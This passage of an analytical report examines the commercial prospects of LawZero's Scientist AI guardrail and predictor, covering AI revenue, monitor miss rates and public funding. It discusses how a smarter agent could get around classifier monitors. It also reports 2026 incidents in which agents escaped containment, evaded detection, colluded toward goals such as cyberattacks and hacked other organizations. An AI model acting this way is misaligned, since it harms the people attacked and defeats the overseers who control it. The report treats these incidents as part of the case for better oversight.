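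Developers could also restrict access to the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring public users from asking how an agent would behave, but an agent that gets its policy from the Predictor relies on answers to such questions at every step. A company that sold such an agent could stop customers from asking directly, but a customer who gave the agent a chemistry task would still benefit from the answers. The company would then have to rely on the guardrail to recognize dangerous tasks.

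## Would customers who want agents buy it?

An agent built from the Predictor may be years away, so LawZero's first customers could buy only probabilities or a guardrail. Most of the visible growth in AI sales comes from other products.

### What businesses are paying for

OpenAI took in US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The newspaper attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and agents that automate work. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) reports that more than half of the revenue came from business customers, partly because they wanted agents that write software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled during the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks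 More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

Anthropic sells even more, at a rate of about US$81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It has also promised to spend US$900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate, so the company needs customers whose work uses a lot of computing, as running agents does.

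These totals don't separate agents from chatbots, and they may not keep growing as fast. In September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's sales at almost US$70 billion a year. Blake reports that the figure later fell to about US$50 billion, partly because of a different accounting method. It was still about US$50 billion at the end of November, and the company was running nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026).

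The AI companies use agents heavily themselves. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, so the finding is about use, not sales. But it means a slower or weaker agent would also slow the company's own research.

The computing available for agents is growing quickly too. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6 times, while their raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If capacity kept growing at 4.6 times a year, it would take less than two months to grow by 27%, the extra computation needed for a guardrail that uses the slow mode selectively. It would take almost three and a half years to grow 192-fold, the increase needed for an agent core that judged 20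 candidate actions slowly at every step.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models, and ask whether there will be enough work for them. If there isn't, companies could run a guardrail on chips that would otherwise be idle. If there is, each chip used to check an agent could instead have run another agent that a customer would pay for.

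### Who might pay for a probability?

Some customers need a judgment and not an action. The three uses of the Predictor would compete in different markets:

| Use | What it could replace | What it could complement | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Risk scores, forecasts and estimates from chatbots | Doctors, lenders, reviewers and researchers choosing experiments | Write software or carry out a task |
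| Guardrail | Existing monitors and some human approvals | Agents that companies already use | Make a weak agent better at its job |
| Agent core | The ordinary agent, if somebody builds a working version | Existing software tools | Compete on price if it searches slowly at every step |

A probability can be worth buying by itself, as in lending. Suppose a bank earns US$800 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses US$6,000 if the borrower defaults. It should lend whenever the probability of default is below 800 ÷ 6,800, or about 12%, so it needs only that probability from the predictor. At the slow mode's illustrative price of about 10 cents per applicant, estimates for 100,000 applicants would cost about US$9,600, which the bank would recover if better estimates prevented two defaults.

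Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than computation here. Banks already have statistical models fitted to their own loan records, and a Scientist AI would have to improve on them. It would also compete with ordinary language models. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol gave fairly consistent probabilities for about 0.2 cents each.

Judgment is also often a small part of a job. A loan officer estimates the risk of default, but also collects documents, writes to the applicant and updates the bank's records. An ordinary agent could do all of this. As Gwern argued about tools, a customer who wants the whole job done has little reason to buy the estimate separately unless it is much better than the agent's.

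Biology researchers now acknowledge using general language models almost as much as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They use the language models for reviewing literature, writing and programming, among other things. A Predictor could help with reviewing literature by judging which findings are likely to be true, but something else would have to write the paper and the code.

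The same comparison is also encouraging for LawZero, because biologists use AlphaFold widely for the one kind of prediction it does very well, even though it can't write a paper either. LawZero (2025) named scientific research and drug discovery as possible uses for its system when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. To follow AlphaFold's example, it would need to find questions that its Predictor answers clearly better than a general model. How often researchers mention a tool is also weak evidence of how much they would pay for it.

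### Selling the guardrail as an add-on

Bengio expects companies to adopt the guardrail more readily than a new kind of model because it "just is an add-on", as he told 80,000 Hours. LawZero has had this market in mind since its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

The buyer could be a company that develops agents or one that uses them. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents the guardrail to businesses as a way to check "the models you're already running". Be Giant likewise describes the aim as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI. A bank might reasonably prefer a check that its agent's developer did not build. But only the developer can cheaply screen actions by probing the agent's internal activity, so an independent guardrail would probably have to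 process more input and cost more.

Rob Wiblin suggested in the interview that banks and militaries might buy a Scientist AI even if it were less capable than ordinary models, since some businesses are wary of agents that might do something disastrous. Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such customers. He added that reliability will become "a crucial selling point" as agents spread.

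A rough calculation supports starting where mistakes are expensive. Suppose one agent task in 10,000 would cause a loss of US$100,000 if nobody stopped it, which is an expected loss of US$10 per task. Suppose also that the company already has a monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's did in Anthropic's test, so US$1.70 of the expected loss remains. A Scientist AI guardrail with the same miss rate and independent errors would catch 83% of what the first monitor missed, saving US$1.41 per task.

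For a 200-action task that costs US$4, selective use of the slow mode would cost about US$1.09. The guardrail would therefore be only just worth buying, and this excludes the cost of the fast queries and of blocking harmless actions. If the loss were US$10 million, the guardrail would save US$141 per task, and the bank could afford to check every action in the slow mode, which would cost US$38.40.

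The calculation depends heavily on the two monitors making different mistakes, which Bengio argues they would. He says companies now use either small classifiers, which a smarter agent could get around, or full language models, which might be dishonest. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic using its Mythos model to monitor itself because it was better at the job than other models. A system trained in a very different way might detect what Mythos misses.

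But both monitors may miss the same ambiguous cases, especially when it is unclear what the user has agreed to. If the new guardrail caught only half of what the first monitor missed, it would save 85 cents per task in the cheaper example, which is less than it would cost. A company could also get some independence between the monitors by using another developer's ordinary model as the second one. Such models are available now, although Bengio would say that nobody can be sure they are honest.

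LawZero and a bank can mean different things by "reliability". The bank wants an agent that rarely pays the wrong account, misreads a contract or falls for a fraudster's message. The safety theorem covers hidden goals, not ordinary mistakes or deliberate attacks. The first guardrail may also be a fine-tuned model that the theorem doesn't cover, so its sales would depend on how it compared in tests with the monitors companies already use.

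### Did the incidents of 2026 create demand?

Several serious incidents in 2026 gave customers a reason to worry about agents. Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Be Giant mentions models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into other organizations.

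OpenAI's business sales nevertheless more than doubled between July and late September, according to Mills, even with Bengio publishing his account of the incidents on 11 September. Most customers evidently kept buying agents. The company's sales were flat in October and November, which may be because customers grew more cautious, but lower prices or competition from Anthropic could also explain it.

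The heads of the leading companies have expressed concern in speeches, but speeches are weak evidence that a company will pay for a guardrail. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio writes that he briefed the United Nations Security Council on the incidents, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his own. He also complains that they have not done enough about the danger.

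Canada and Germany did fund LawZero, which cited the recent incidents when it announced the money in September. But Canada was not motivated only by concern about agents, since its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", as Riehl reported. The government funding, the Gates Foundation's grant and the computing resources that NVIDIA donated all support research rather than buy a finished guardrail. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so a bank alarmed by the incidents could not have bought a guardrail from it.

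The computing power companies use for their own monitors is better evidence of demand. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, already accepts significant computing overhead to monitor its GPT-6 Astra model. But companies also work hard to reduce that overhead, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers, and LawZero's customers would probably ask for similar reductions.

Claude Code's automatic check appeals to users because it saves them from approving every step. This suggests that a guardrail may sell better as a way to reduce supervision than as protection from a rare disaster. If an employee who earns US$60 an hour spends five minutes checking each task, each check costs US$5. A guardrail that let the employee check only one task in ten would save an average of US$4.50 per task. Ordinary monitors offer the same kind of saving, so LawZero would need evidence that customers can safely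 leave more tasks unchecked with its guardrail than with an ordinary monitor.

### If it is more capable, why has nobody adopted it?

Wiblin asked why companies were not investing in a method that Bengio expects to be more capable. Bengio answered that he had not published his mathematics and that competition took up all of the companies' attention.

The first explanation no longer applies, since the paper with the safety theorem was out by July. But the paper includes no experiments on capability, so a company that cared only about performance would have learned little from it.

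The second explanation is partly convincing. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to the new method would fall behind its main competitor if the method failed. If progress is proportional to staff, a year of this would set the company back about two and a half months, which could be enough to lose first place. A company that is a year behind has less to lose from a further delay, and success could put it ahead. Bengio found this argument plausible but did not name a company that might take the risk.

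However, a company could try the method without moving a fifth of its staff, because a small team could run a small-scale comparison like the one LawZero plans. Even if the comparison cost US$10 million, Anthropic would earn that in a little over an hour at its October rate.

Competition also doesn't always stop companies from changing their methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic released their own within about six months. They moved quickly because they could see that the method worked. Nobody has published such a result for Scientist AI. That probably explains companies' lack of interest better than inattention alone. A company may also have tried something similar without telling anybody.

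The companies' inaction should therefore lower confidence in Bengio's claim, but not by much. Suppose we start with even odds that the method is more capable. The chance that no company would have visibly adopted it by now might be 80% if it is more capable, because there is so little evidence for the method yet, and close to 100% if it is not. The odds then fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one successful experiment would matter more than another year without visible adoption.

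The incentives to adopt Scientist AI for its safety benefits are even weaker. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that many leaders of AI companies share his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to have any good influence. A year earlier, he had said that companies could make "the fast buck" with agents. He adds in his October essay that the companies' leaders face pressure from shareholders. Anthropic may soon have many more shareholders, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

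Bengio argued that a safe and competitive method would change this, because companies would gain commercially by using it. Wiblin replied that this depends on the cost. He also worried that the companies are moving so fast that they might overlook even good experimental results. Bengio shared the concern and said the best response was to give them enough evidence to make them pay attention.

### What public money changes

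Public funding removes the need to earn back the cost of development. Suppose LawZero spends US$200 million on a guardrail that goes on to check a billion tasks. A company would have to charge 20 cents per task to recover that money, but LawZero would not. Somebody would still have to pay the running cost, which was US$1.09 per task in the earlier example. Public funding would therefore lower the total price by only about 16%, from US$1.29 to US$1.09 per task.

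Falling prices for computation could help more. Stewart (2026) says in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If computation became ten times cheaper, checking every action slowly would add US$3.84 to a task instead of US$38.40. The agent's cost would fall by the same factor, and the guardrail would still use 9.6 times as much computation as the agent. That ratio would still matter to a company running millions of routine tasks, though a bank worried about a large loss would care about the lower price.

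Public money is most useful where the benefits go to people who are not customers. Suppose an agent's mistake causes US$100,000 of damage, but the company using the agent bears only 10% of it. In the earlier example, the guardrail would save society US$1.41 per task but the company only US$0.14, so the company would not buy it for US$1.09. A government could pay the difference or make the company liable for all the damage. Bengio favours public pressure and legal incentives such as liability, which could make investment in safety profitable even in the short term.

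Governments could also pay for the full-scale system that companies are unwilling to try. Bengio writes that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more in funding. He told 80,000 Hours that a coalition of countries might develop a safer method that overtakes the companies' current one. He said that because the resulting AI would be reliable, those countries could use it in more places, and they would have something to offer in international negotiations. Wiblin thought such a group would struggle to beat the largest companies using the companies' own approach but might have a chance with a different one. He also warned that governments with very powerful AI could oppress their own people or others.

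Because it doesn't depend on sales, a publicly funded organization can continue for years without finding out whether banks or hospitals would use its product. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that neither market nor government pressure will compromise its work on safety, but two governments have now committed far more money than its philanthropic backers have. The governments could make further funding conditional on trials with real users. For instance, they could run the guardrail on agents in their own departments and publish how many dangerous actions it caught that existing monitors missed.
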